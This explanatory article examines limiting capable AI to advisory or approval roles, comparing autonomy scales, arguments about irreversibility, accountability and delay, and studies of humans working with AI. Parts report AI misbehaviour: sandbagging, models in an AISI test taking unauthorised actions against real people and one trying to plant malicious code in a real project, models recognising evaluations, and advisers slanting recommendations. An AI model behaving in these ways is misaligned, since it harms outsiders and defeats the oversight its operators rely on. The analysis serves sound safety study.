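# Deliberately deploying capable AI below its capability ceiling

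## What does it mean to use an AI below its full ability?

An organisation deploys an artificial intelligence (AI) system below its capability ceiling when the system could do a whole job well but people still keep part of it for themselves. The capability ceiling is the hardest work the system can do reliably when only its own ability limits it. Organisations decide task by task how much the AI may finish without a person. A hospital whose program can read scans and issue reports well might have it only mark suspicious areas for a radiologist, who then writes the report. A software company might use an AI agent, a program built around an AI model that works through a task in several steps using tools such as a web browser or a payment system. Even if the agent could reliably change live code by itself, the company might make it wait until an engineer agrees.

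Two ways of using an AI below its full ability are common. In an advisory role, the AI informs or recommends, and a person decides and acts. In an approval role, the AI prepares an action and carries it out only after a person agrees. The alternative to both is direct action, in which the AI carries out a decision that no person has specifically approved.

### Ability, autonomy and the final say

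The word "autonomous" often covers three separate properties. Capability is what a system can do. The level of autonomy is how far its designers let it act without human involvement, whatever its ability. Decision authority is the right to make the final choice, which an organisation or a law can give to a person or to the AI.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make without changing the model, its tools or its surroundings. A highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a much weaker agent can run unattended if its task is simple and well bounded.

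An AI's ability limits how much autonomy makes sense, though it does not determine the amount. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, which is about regulated settings such as public administration, Safin and Balta (2026) point out that the more an agent acts alone, the fewer chances people have to correct its errors. A highly autonomous agent is therefore reliable only if its owners restrict it to what the model can handle unaided. In their view, low autonomy in high-stakes work is often a deliberate choice to keep decision authority with a person, rather than a deficiency.

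Both papers also distinguish an agent's autonomy from what it can access and change. They call the latter agency, but "reach" is also a fair description. An agent that does sums all day unsupervised, with only a calculator, has a lot of autonomy but little reach. Reach matters here mainly because some actions are hard to undo. Safin and Balta assign drafts and pending records a lower level of reach than payments and final submissions, which are hard to reverse. A payment is just as hard to recover when a manager approved it as when the software sent it by itself.

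### One invoice under four arrangements

Suppose a furniture maker receives about 600 invoices a month. Its AI assistant can check each invoice against the purchase order and delivery note, then pay it through the company's bank, all at least as accurately as the accounts clerk. An invoice for €8,400 arrives from the usual timber supplier. The amount matches the order, but the bank account number is new. The supplier may have changed banks, or a fraudster may have copied its letterhead.

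In an advisory role, the assistant has no access to the bank. It reports that the amount matches the order, points out the new account number and recommends a phone call to the supplier. The clerk decides whether to call, whether to believe the answer and whether to pay, and then enters any payment by hand.

In an approval role, the assistant fills in the payment, adds a note about the account number and places the payment in a queue. No money moves until the clerk presses a button. The clerk now checks the work instead of doing it, which takes far less time and also means the clerk handles the documents much less.

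The company might instead let the assistant act directly within set limits. Its managers write a rule that the assistant may pay an invoice without asking if it is under €2,000, matches an order and names an account already on file. Everything else goes to the clerk for approval. The timber invoice fails two of these conditions, so it goes to the clerk, while the assistant pays several hundred small invoices that nobody reviews. The managers have made one decision about a class of payments instead of deciding on each payment separately.

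Under direct action with later review, the assistant pays every invoice when it falls due, and the clerk checks the week's payments on Friday. This protects later payments better than the ones being checked. If the new account belongs to a fraudster, the money will have been gone for three days by Friday. The clerk can ask the bank to recall it, though that probably won't work, and can have the rule tightened so that the assistant holds the next such invoice.

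The assistant is equally capable in all four versions, but its autonomy increases from each version to the next. Authority to decide on payments also passes from the clerk to the assistant, first for small sums and then for all of them. But autonomy and authority don't have to change together. Suppose the company keeps the approval button but gives the clerk ten seconds per payment and requires a written justification for every refusal. The assistant still waits for the click, so its designed autonomy is the same, but the clerk has lost most of the final say. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists this kind of "rubber stamping", in which disengaged users approve actions without care, among the open problems of the approval role.

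Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice or to miss a problem it does not flag. It occurs if the assistant overlooks the new account number and the clerk approves the payment because no warning appeared. Skill decay, also called deskilling, is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. It underlies what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation. The fallback consists of the people and procedures that take over when the AI fails or someone switches it off. In this example, it is a clerk who can still match invoices by hand and has a working bank login.

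### Scales of automation and autonomy

Engineers graded such arrangements long before language models existed. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, set out ten levels of automation. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At levels 2 to 4 it lists the options, narrows them to a few, or suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto it. From level 7 upwards it acts without consulting the person. It always informs them afterwards at level 7, only if asked at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

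The ladder rates a whole system with one number, which is too coarse for most real systems. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. In its advisory role, the furniture maker's assistant gathers and analyses almost everything, recommends a choice and has no part in the payment. Holding an AI below its ceiling can therefore mean using its full ability in the early stages and none of it in the last.

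Parasuraman and colleagues also stressed that automation changes what people do and doesn't merely take work off them. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently doing a function that a human formerly carried out. That definition covers the payment itself but not the clerk's checking, a task that didn't exist before the assistant was introduced.

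Feng and colleagues built their scale for AI agents around the role left to the user. To show that this role can vary while the agent's ability stays the same, they imagined giving the same request five times to one agent with a fixed model and fixed tools (web browsing, running code, writing documents). The request was to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

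A user acting as operator plans the research and opens the sources, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises on request. A collaborator can edit the plan the agent drafts, shares the tasks with the agent, and can take over the agent's share at any moment. A consultant can comment, redirect and pause, but the agent does the planning and the work, and the user may have no means of taking over. The agent consults an approver only when it is stuck or needs a password or a signature on a consequential step. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. The framework also includes a proposal for outside bodies to certify the highest level at which an agent may run.

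The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a shorter scale, which *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) presents alongside several others. The OECD scale has four levels: the system only recommends, acts if a person approves, acts unless a person stops it, or acts with no human involvement. The table shows roughly where the four invoice arrangements fall on each scale.

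| Arrangement | Sheridan and Verplank | Feng and colleagues | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory role | Levels 2 to 4 | Operator | Only recommends |
| Approval role | Level 5 | Approver | Acts if a person approves |
| Direct action within set bounds | Level 7 inside the bounds, level 5 outside | Approver | Acts alone inside the bounds, needs approval outside |
| Direct action with later review | Level 7 | Close to observer | Acts alone |

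The "approver" entry appears twice because the user in that role can specify beforehand which actions need approval. The user might list "every payment" or only "payments of €2,000 or more", which are very different restrictions. A rule that gives only a level on a scale is therefore vague until it also includes which actions the level covers and up to what size.

Autonomy is also difficult to measure separately from ability. Lassiter and Bent observe that most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Feng and colleagues instead propose an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent first attempts the tasks with no user. If it misses a chosen pass mark, a standby user gives approvals in the next round, then advice, then closer help, until the agent passes. The help it needed determines its autonomy level. This measures human involvement, but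 a weak agent that needs help and a strong agent built to wait for permission could receive the same level, so an evaluator would still have to find out why the agent stopped.

### What the subject leaves out

Deliberately using an AI below its full ability differs from three similar cases. A model may hide its ability, for instance by deliberately doing badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. The people in charge then do not know what the system can do, whereas the limits discussed here are imposed knowingly. A developer may also withhold a model from release, so outside users get neither advice nor actions from it. Finally, a model may be too weak for the task. If the furniture maker's assistant misread one invoice in five, keeping it away from the bank would be an ordinary precaution against its errors.

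Deliberate use below the ceiling differs from that last case because the same model would do the work reliably if the restriction were lifted. This is often hard to establish, since an organisation seldom knows exactly where the ceiling lies.

### How much current agents can do

The best-known attempt to locate the ceiling is the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with 50% probability, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's figures in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks with checkable answers that take a human about a working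 week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. These are mostly software tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that the step from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Models do worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. METR also asked models to design AI evaluations for its own research, and Faisal reports that its staff found none of the evaluations good enough to use. The best model reached "borderline above the bar", though, while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on work tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

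So the ceiling is high, uneven and rising fast. For a growing range of work, owners now have to decide what an agent may do, whereas two years ago the agent would have been too weak to do the work. The published time horizons are not enough to base that decision on. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its test tasks as "cleaner" than real paid work, and explains that measuring a horizon at 99% reliability accurately would take many more tasks, and very short ones. Even at 99% reliability, the furniture maker's assistant would mishandle about six invoices a month. The company would have to test the assistant on its own invoices to learn how often it would pay the wrong account.

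## Why hold a capable AI to giving advice, and what is said against it?

If the furniture maker tested its assistant on a year of old invoices and found that it made fewer mistakes than the clerk, the managers might still want a person to give final approval, for reasons unrelated to the error rate on ordinary invoices. People who favour such limits mostly argue that some actions can't be undone, that a model's aims are uncertain, that someone must be able to answer for a decision, and that people lose something when they stop deciding. Critics reply that the limits lead to avoidable deaths and waste money, that agents do better work than tools, and that advice is less safe than it looks.

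### Irreversible actions

Even a very good AI will sometimes be wrong. Checking its work afterwards is usually enough if people can reverse the mistake, but otherwise only a check before the action helps. So a person should agree before an AI does anything irreversible, however rarely it errs.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind call for stricter limits on making a trade, deleting a database or sending an email to an outsider than on drafting the email or flagging a database entry. Irreversible actions are often small and common, like sending an email, but some are enormous. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) recall that in 1980 computers falsely reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the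 error only because they compared different warning systems.

Waiting can also be irreversible, which weakens this argument. A patient may die while a treatment order sits in a doctor's queue, and a bank that waits for an analyst before blocking a suspicious transfer may lose the money for good. The argument also depends on an unstated premise that the person will catch the AI's errors, and tests of human approval give reason to doubt it.

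Defenders can answer that designers can often choose whether an action is final. They can hold a payment for a day, or keep deleted files in an archive for a month, and then let the AI act alone. A prior check is most valuable when the action can't be made reversible, an error would be grave, and a short wait would do little harm. A missile launch meets all three conditions, while emergency treatment usually doesn't meet the last. The argument therefore supports limits on particular actions much better than it supports limiting an AI to advice across a whole job.

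### Aims that nobody can confirm

An AI acting alone will meet situations that its developers never tested. Its behavior in them depends partly on the aims that training gave it, and nobody can yet confirm what those are. A capable system with the wrong aims could do great damage if it has the means to act. On these premises, people should keep authority over serious decisions until better tests exist.

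The premise about confirmation has strong support. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled method exists for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training simply taught the models to score well on them.

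Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a detailed attempt to fill this gap. The company, which develops the Claude models, concludes that the models covered are "very unlikely" to have severe and pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the training these models actually received, and an assessment of the finished models. Each of these grounds alone supports at most "unlikely". Anthropic reaches "very unlikely" by combining them, which is reasonable if they are largely independent. But a model that recognises when it is being tested could look good on several of them at once, and Anthropic acknowledges that such recognition may be more common than it believes.

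METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and based on the report alone. Anthropic had the right to veto it, but redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Their main reason for thinking the risk was low weakens as models become more capable, so it offers less reassurance to anyone planning to give a stronger model more authority.

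An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, shows how internet access lets a model affect people outside a test. In a cybersecurity test in July 2026, models that testers had deliberately connected to the internet took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. AISI's *Incident Report* records that a human maintainer refused the code and that investigators found no resulting real-world harm. If the models had been offline, they could still have written the same code and messages, but nobody outside the test would have received them.

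AISI researchers later replayed the episode in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often continued the attack in situations where, when asked separately, it said the attack would harm real people. Five of the six other models tested did the same, although for three of those five the gap was no longer clear when the researchers reworded the question. This is a problem for anyone who judges a model by what it says about right and wrong. It also gives some direct support to the advisory role, because the same model answered a question correctly but acted wrongly during a long task.

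Critics reasonably object that if an AI's aims had to be confirmed before it was given authority, the same standard would rule out every person. An employer cannot confirm a new bookkeeper's aims, so it checks references, starts with small sums, audits the books and extends its trust as the record grows.

But the comparison with a bookkeeper is weaker than it looks. Bookkeepers differ from one another, work at human speed and can go to prison. Copies of one model share the same flaws, so their good records are not independent. They may also work in thousands of companies at once, so a failure could appear in many places together. A clean record on small tasks is also weak evidence of how a model will handle large ones if it can tell them apart. The comparison is still sound where the possible loss is small and capped. Without knowing a model's deepest aims, the furniture maker's managers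 can let it pay known suppliers from an account that holds only a week's money.

Any such cap has to be enforced as well as stated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models gained access to outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

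### Someone has to answer for the decision

People affected by a serious decision need someone who can explain it, change it and bear the consequences if it was wrong. An AI cannot pay damages or lose a professional licence, and if only a person can fill this role, a person should make the decision. In a related argument, Tomašev and colleagues say that delegation always includes assigning responsibility and authority as well as dividing up the work. They worry especially about chains in which one agent passes a task to another. If each agent carries out any request that breaks no explicit rule, a small misunderstanding can pass down the whole chain unquestioned.

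But a person can be responsible for a decision without having made it. Manufacturers answer for faulty products, and employers for much of what their staff do. The managers who let the assistant pay invoices under €2,000 can answer for all of those payments because they wrote the rule. Requiring a person to approve each payment may even make the blame less fair. A clerk who has ten seconds for each one is roughly what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control.

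That objection succeeds for invoices, but it is weaker where people are owed reasons as well as compensation. Someone who loses a disability benefit wants to put their case to an official who understands it and can reverse the decision. Compensation from the software company two years later is a poor substitute. The official needs time, access to the evidence and a real right to disagree with the AI. This favours having the AI advise the official over having the official hurriedly approve the AI's decisions. The argument applies mainly to decisions about people's rights, liberty or livelihood.

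### What people lose when they stop deciding

Even if an AI adviser and an autonomous agent were equally accurate and equally well behaved, there would still be an argument for the adviser. People learn what they value by making choices and living with the results, and they keep influence over their society partly because others need their decisions. If AI systems make the decisions, people lose that way of learning and that source of influence. They should therefore keep deciding some things even when an AI would decide better.

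The economist Daron Acemoglu defends a version of this view in *Two models for agentic AI*, a Gulf Times essay that contrasts "AI as adviser" with "autonomous AI". He thinks that making decisions is part of human learning and flourishing, and that a technology industry focused on autonomous agents would automate many more jobs. But he gives the most weight to bargaining. When one company buys a component from another, both gain from the trade but want different prices. A buyer known never to compromise can force the price down if the seller has no other buyer. Most people don't bargain this way because they lack the nerve and care about their reputation. A company could train an AI agent never to compromise, and if both sides had such agents, negotiations that people would have settled could fail. An AI adviser might also recommend refusing to compromise, but a person could reject that advice.

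Much of this is open to question. Choosing what to delegate is itself an exercise of agency, and few people feel diminished by paying their rent through a standing order. An AI that only advises can also eliminate jobs, if one clerk with good advice can do the work of three. And a company that wants to bargain hard could order its human negotiators to follow the AI's advice. Acemoglu offers a plausible account of commercial incentives but no evidence that deployed agents bargain this way, and developers could equally train agents to seek a settlement.

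A more careful version of the argument is that companies and ministries may each gain by delegating a task to AI, while their decisions together leave people with less say over how things turn out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes how this loss could become permanent: AI systems take over consequential authority, people's ability to influence events declines, and finally people lose any realistic means of restoring it. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step needs its own evidence. Delegation alone does not amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may keep effective rights to decide, ways to replace the system and institutions able to revise the arrangement.

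So being able to take a decision back from an AI matters more than having a person make it every time. A city could let software run its traffic lights for decades without losing much self-government, as long as the council could change the software's instructions or replace it. Its ability to do so depends partly on whether anyone keeps the necessary skills.

### Tools and agents

People who favour restricting capable AI disagree about how much to restrict it. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, a critique of an organisation that worked on giving future AI safe goals. He thought it had neglected an easier option, which was to build AI as a tool rather than an agent. A tool would work out which action best served some purpose and show it to the user, along with likely consequences and alternatives, while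 an agent would carry the action out. His example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than its users can but lets them ignore any route they dislike. On this view, a very capable AI could stay in an advisory role and still give its users most of the benefit, without anyone first having to solve the problem of giving it safe goals.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues went further in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). An ordinary model that gives advice may still have learned goals in training, so they proposed a "Scientist AI" with no goals, built to describe the world accurately without preferring any outcome in it. One part would generate theories that might explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities attached. They also suggested using it as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist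 AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and the surrounding software would block the action if the estimate was above a set threshold.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, made a broader policy proposal in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He is most concerned about systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and his definition of Tool AI includes powerful systems that lack at least one of these. This could cover a general and intelligent system that does not act by itself, but also a narrow system that is highly autonomous, such as a self-driving car, so the proposal leaves room for a good deal of direct action.

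Mitchell and colleagues oppose only the highest of the five levels of agent they distinguish, though their title suggests a broader objection. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successive levels above that, the model selects a path through the program, then chooses which tools to call, then decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, the system writes and runs its own code beyond limits that people have set. They would presumably accept a coding agent confined to a closed test environment, even if it wrote and ran new code.

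Mitchell and colleagues base their case on claims about agents from research, marketing, industry surveys and news reports, which they sorted under 14 values such as privacy and efficiency. They concluded that risks to safety, security and privacy rise with each step in autonomy. For efficiency and several other values, benefits and risks rise together. The paper gives a useful list of possible harms, but it measures no accident rates. Its statement that full autonomy has "no clear benefit" also fits poorly with its finding that assistance to users grows with autonomy. The paper mentions the view that advanced AI could offset human error, but replies only that people should always keep some control, which doesn't address what to do when human control causes the error.

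The best-known reply to the whole idea is Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Branwen accepts that tools might be safer but expects agents to displace them, because a company that insists on tools will get slower work and worse answers. Agents work faster because they do not wait for a person. They also learn more and reason better than a system that passively answers questions, because they are trained to choose well which data to study, which experiment to run, how long to work on a problem and when to look something up.

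Ten years later, much of this looks right. The systems with METR's longest time horizons are agents that use tools and work through many steps. But Branwen's point about thinking doesn't show that an agent needs much reach. Searching a library, running a calculation and checking one's own work require autonomy but very little reach, and the furniture maker's assistant could do all of them without a bank login. An organisation can therefore keep much of an agent's advantage in reasoning and withhold only the actions that affect the outside world. Bengio can't use this answer as easily, because his design also removes goals from the system's reasoning. Nor does it address the other half of Branwen's argument, that a person who has to approve or carry out each action will be slower and more expensive than an agent. For that reason, some expect competition between firms to erode such limits.

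### The people harmed by waiting

If an automatic system would harm fewer people than the current human arrangement, then keeping the human arrangement means more people are harmed. This objection to restriction is hard to answer, but it is easy to overlook because newspapers can name a person killed by a driverless car, while nobody knows which of last year's crashes the car would have prevented.

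In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation simulated American road deaths under many different assumptions about self-driving cars. They compared allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them earlier saved more lives in nearly all of the simulated futures, and the difference could reach hundreds of thousands over several decades. The results depend on how quickly the cars spread and improve, which Kalra and Groves did not claim to know, but the simulations show that waiting for a nearly perfect machine can lead to more deaths.

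Comparing an AI acting alone with an unaided person can overstate the harm of limiting the AI to advice, because a person with good advice may do better than a person alone. Suppose a hospital's doctors wrongly send home 5 in every 1,000 emergency patients, and a program acting alone would wrongly send home 2. With 100,000 patients a year, replacing the unaided doctors with the program would prevent 300 errors. If doctors who see the program's advice make 3 errors per 1,000, limiting the program to advice leads to 100 more errors a year than letting it act alone. If they reject good advice so often that they still make 5, it leads to 300 more.

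Delay is a drawback even when the AI and the person are equally accurate. A clerk who takes two minutes to approve each of 600 invoices a month spends 20 hours on the task. In a hospital, waiting for approval may delay treatment. Tomašev and colleagues note that in critical work, the cost of rigorous monitoring can make an AI more expensive than a person doing the job. An organisation may then pay for both the AI and its supervision and get little benefit from either.

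Supporters of restriction can reply that an average error rate does not show how bad the worst cases are. Tests usually measure performance in ordinary conditions, and a fault in one widely used program can affect every hospital that uses it at once. A regulator can also lift a restriction later, but may find it much harder to withdraw a system that everyone has come to depend on.

This reply is strong when the possible damage has no clear upper limit, as with an AI that could attack computer networks or design other AI systems, but weak for a narrow medical program with a well-measured failure rate and a working off-switch. In the medical case, anyone who wants to limit the better system to giving advice should have to estimate how many patients that choice will harm.

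### Is advice safe?

An adviser can have a great deal of power over a decision, though both sides of the debate tend to treat advice as the harmless option. If a hiring program reads 400 applications and shows a manager the best five, it has already rejected 395 before the manager chooses one person. The order in which it lists the five and what it includes in each summary also affect the manager's choice. The manager formally has the authority to decide, but to exercise it in full, they would have to read many of the applications that the program was meant to spare them.

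Uncertainty about a model's aims is therefore a problem for advisers as well. A model with the wrong aims might pursue them by leaving out an option or overstating the evidence for another. If thousands of companies consult the same model, a slight bias in its recommendations could move a market without any user noticing. Acemoglu's contrast between advisers and agents assumes that the advice is reliable and useful, but much of the doubt is about whether it is. Bengio's design is meant to remove the motive for slanted advice, since a Scientist AI would have no stake in what its user does, though someone would still have to choose which questions to ask it.

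People may also find it hard to disagree with a very capable adviser. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "authority gradient" from aviation, where a large gap in experience or status can keep junior crew members from voicing concerns. They apply it to agents that are reluctant to challenge instructions, but a junior doctor facing a program that is nearly always right is in much the same position as those crew members. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people are more likely to misplace their trust in a system that is correct most of the time. They find this risk, along with the risk of false information, even at the lowest of their five levels.

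When a user acts on bad advice, the damage may be the same as if an agent had acted alone. If the assistant reports that the new bank account is genuine and the clerk believes it, the €8,400 still goes to the fraudster. The advisory role adds a chance to catch the error and limits speed, since a clerk can enter only so many payments in a day. The chance of catching an error depends heavily on how easy the advice is to check. A driver can see that a suggested route leads into a lake, and a mathematician can run a proof through a checking program without understanding every step. But a minister who receives a 300-page economic plan has no comparable test, and may have asked for the plan because nobody in the ministry could write one. The further an AI's ability exceeds that of its users, the less their agreement protects them, unless the advice comes in a form they can verify independently.

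Limiting an AI to an advisory role offers very little protection against malicious users. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people can cause severe harm with systems that have hardly any autonomy. A fraudster who wants a convincing letter from a timber supplier needs only the text, and can send it himself. The person supplies the aim and carries out the plan, so the AI takes no unwanted action that an approval step could stop. Protection has to come from controls on who can use the model and from its refusal of dangerous requests, and an organisation needs both whatever level of autonomy it chooses.

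## Do people advised by an AI decide better than the AI alone?

People advised by an AI usually decide better than people without it. But when the AI is the better decision-maker, they usually do worse than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, an AI did alone, and the two did together.

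The experiments used different yardsticks, such as accuracy, error and quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to a common measure called Hedges' g. It is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which describes how widely individual scores spread. A small correction removes a bias that appears in small samples:

g = (mean₁ − mean₂) / s × (1 − 3 / (4(n₁ + n₂) − 9))

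Here s is the pooled standard deviation of the two groups, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in them. Suppose an AI alone averages 80 points on a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10. If people working with the AI have a g of −0.23 relative to the AI alone, they average about 77.7 points.

Overall, combinations of people and AI scored 0.64 standard deviations above people alone, but 0.23 below the better of the person and the AI (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The second comparison is slightly harsh on the combinations, because whichever scored higher in a given experiment tends to have benefited from chance. It is still the right comparison for an organisation that could use either one alone.

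### Who is better alone

People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (g = +0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so these are mostly tests of AI as an adviser.

One experiment in the collection tested several tasks with the same interface and the same pool of participants. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people advised by the AI 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people advised by the AI 90%. People who can overrule an AI improve on its accuracy only if they correct more answers than they spoil. They did so with the birds, for a net gain of 17 percentage points over the AI alone, but with the hotel reviews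 they spoiled more answers than they corrected, for a net loss of 4 points.

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the AI. This is plausible, though the experiments were not designed to test it. If it is right, it weakens the case for using the AI as an adviser, because an organisation that holds an AI below its capability ceiling often has staff who are worse at the task than the AI, and they may not know when to distrust it.

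The results also differed by type of task, and the difference between deciding and creating was statistically significant. When people chose among fixed options, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g of −0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, the estimate was positive (+0.19), but it rested on only 34 results and could be zero. In creative work, a person can supply the idea and let the AI do the routine parts. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then picked an answer. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task. Showing people the AI's explanation or its confidence made no significant difference.

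### Experiments with generative AI

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI, and there was some reason to think the losses would fade. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

The losses have persisted with newer models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis in October for generative AI only. AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier collection. People with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations above people alone. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

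The −0.35 estimate is less certain than the size of the database suggests. Experiments that test the AI alone may differ from the rest. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage themselves. But the new result agrees with the old one, which came from different studies of different technology. People and AI also did better together when they divided the work than when both did all of it. This may be useful for design, but it is a correlation across experiments, and nobody has yet shown that dividing the work caused the improvement.

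### Physicians with language models

Medical trials test experts on tasks that resemble their work. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All of them could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use the language model GPT-4. Graders who did not know who had written each answer awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and sensible next steps. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored a median of 92%.

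Two features of the design favored the model. The researchers refined its instructions beforehand, while the physicians wrote their own. Clinicians had also already examined the patients and chosen what to write down, so the model never had to question a patient. Goh and colleagues warn against treating the result as support for diagnosis without a physician.

A better procedure closed much of the gap. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested 70 clinicians on the same cases with a version of GPT-4 set up to assess each case, compare its assessment with the clinician's, and point out where they disagreed. Clinicians scored 75% before seeing the AI's opinion. With it, they scored 85% if the AI went first and 82% if they wrote down their own answer first. The AI alone scored 87% or 90% (the paper gives both figures), which was not significantly better than the clinicians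 who used it. The AI's advice was less independent than intended, though. When clinicians entered their answers first, its assessment seemed to be biased toward them, despite instructions to analyse the case before looking at those answers.

GPT-4 also improved physicians' treatment decisions in a trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*. Among 92 physicians, those with the model scored 6.5 percentage points higher but took about two minutes longer per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*.

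In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In about half of them, an AI listened and displayed possible diagnoses. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, which included the right one 62.3% of the time without the AI and 74.6% with it. Assisted doctors did not differ significantly from the AI alone, but the study was so small that their odds of being right could have been less than half the AI's or more than three times as high. The unassisted doctors could not look anything up, which probably made the AI seem more useful than it would be in a clinic. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the product.

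The AI can also be much weaker than the people it advises. In *AI-Based EMG Reporting*, Gorenshtein, Weisblat and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 200 patients who needed electrical tests of their nerves and muscles to two groups. For one half, a group of AI agents drafted the report and a physician corrected it. For the other half, a physician wrote the report alone. Senior specialists scored the reports' findings and diagnoses from 0 to 1. The AI's uncorrected drafts averaged 0.70, while the corrected reports and the physicians' own both averaged 0.94. Physicians correcting the AI's drafts therefore produced better reports than the AI alone, but no better on average than those physicians wrote alone. They also rated the system only 1.7 out of 5 for reducing their workload.

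| Trial and measure | Person alone | Person with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues: share of points on written cases | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues: share of points on written cases | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% or 90% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues: right diagnosis among up to three | 62.3% | 74.6% | No significant difference from person with AI |
| Gorenshtein and colleagues: report quality from 0 to 1 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.70 |

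None of these trials shows physicians with AI clearly outperforming both physicians alone and the AI alone. That result was most likely in the nerve and muscle trial, where physicians did better than the AI, but their score of 0.94 left little room for improvement.

### Underweighting and double counting

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tried to find out why experts get so little from a good adviser. They had 227 professional radiologists look at chest X-rays and estimate the probability that each patient had various conditions. Along with the X-ray, the radiologists saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The researchers compared these estimates with the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

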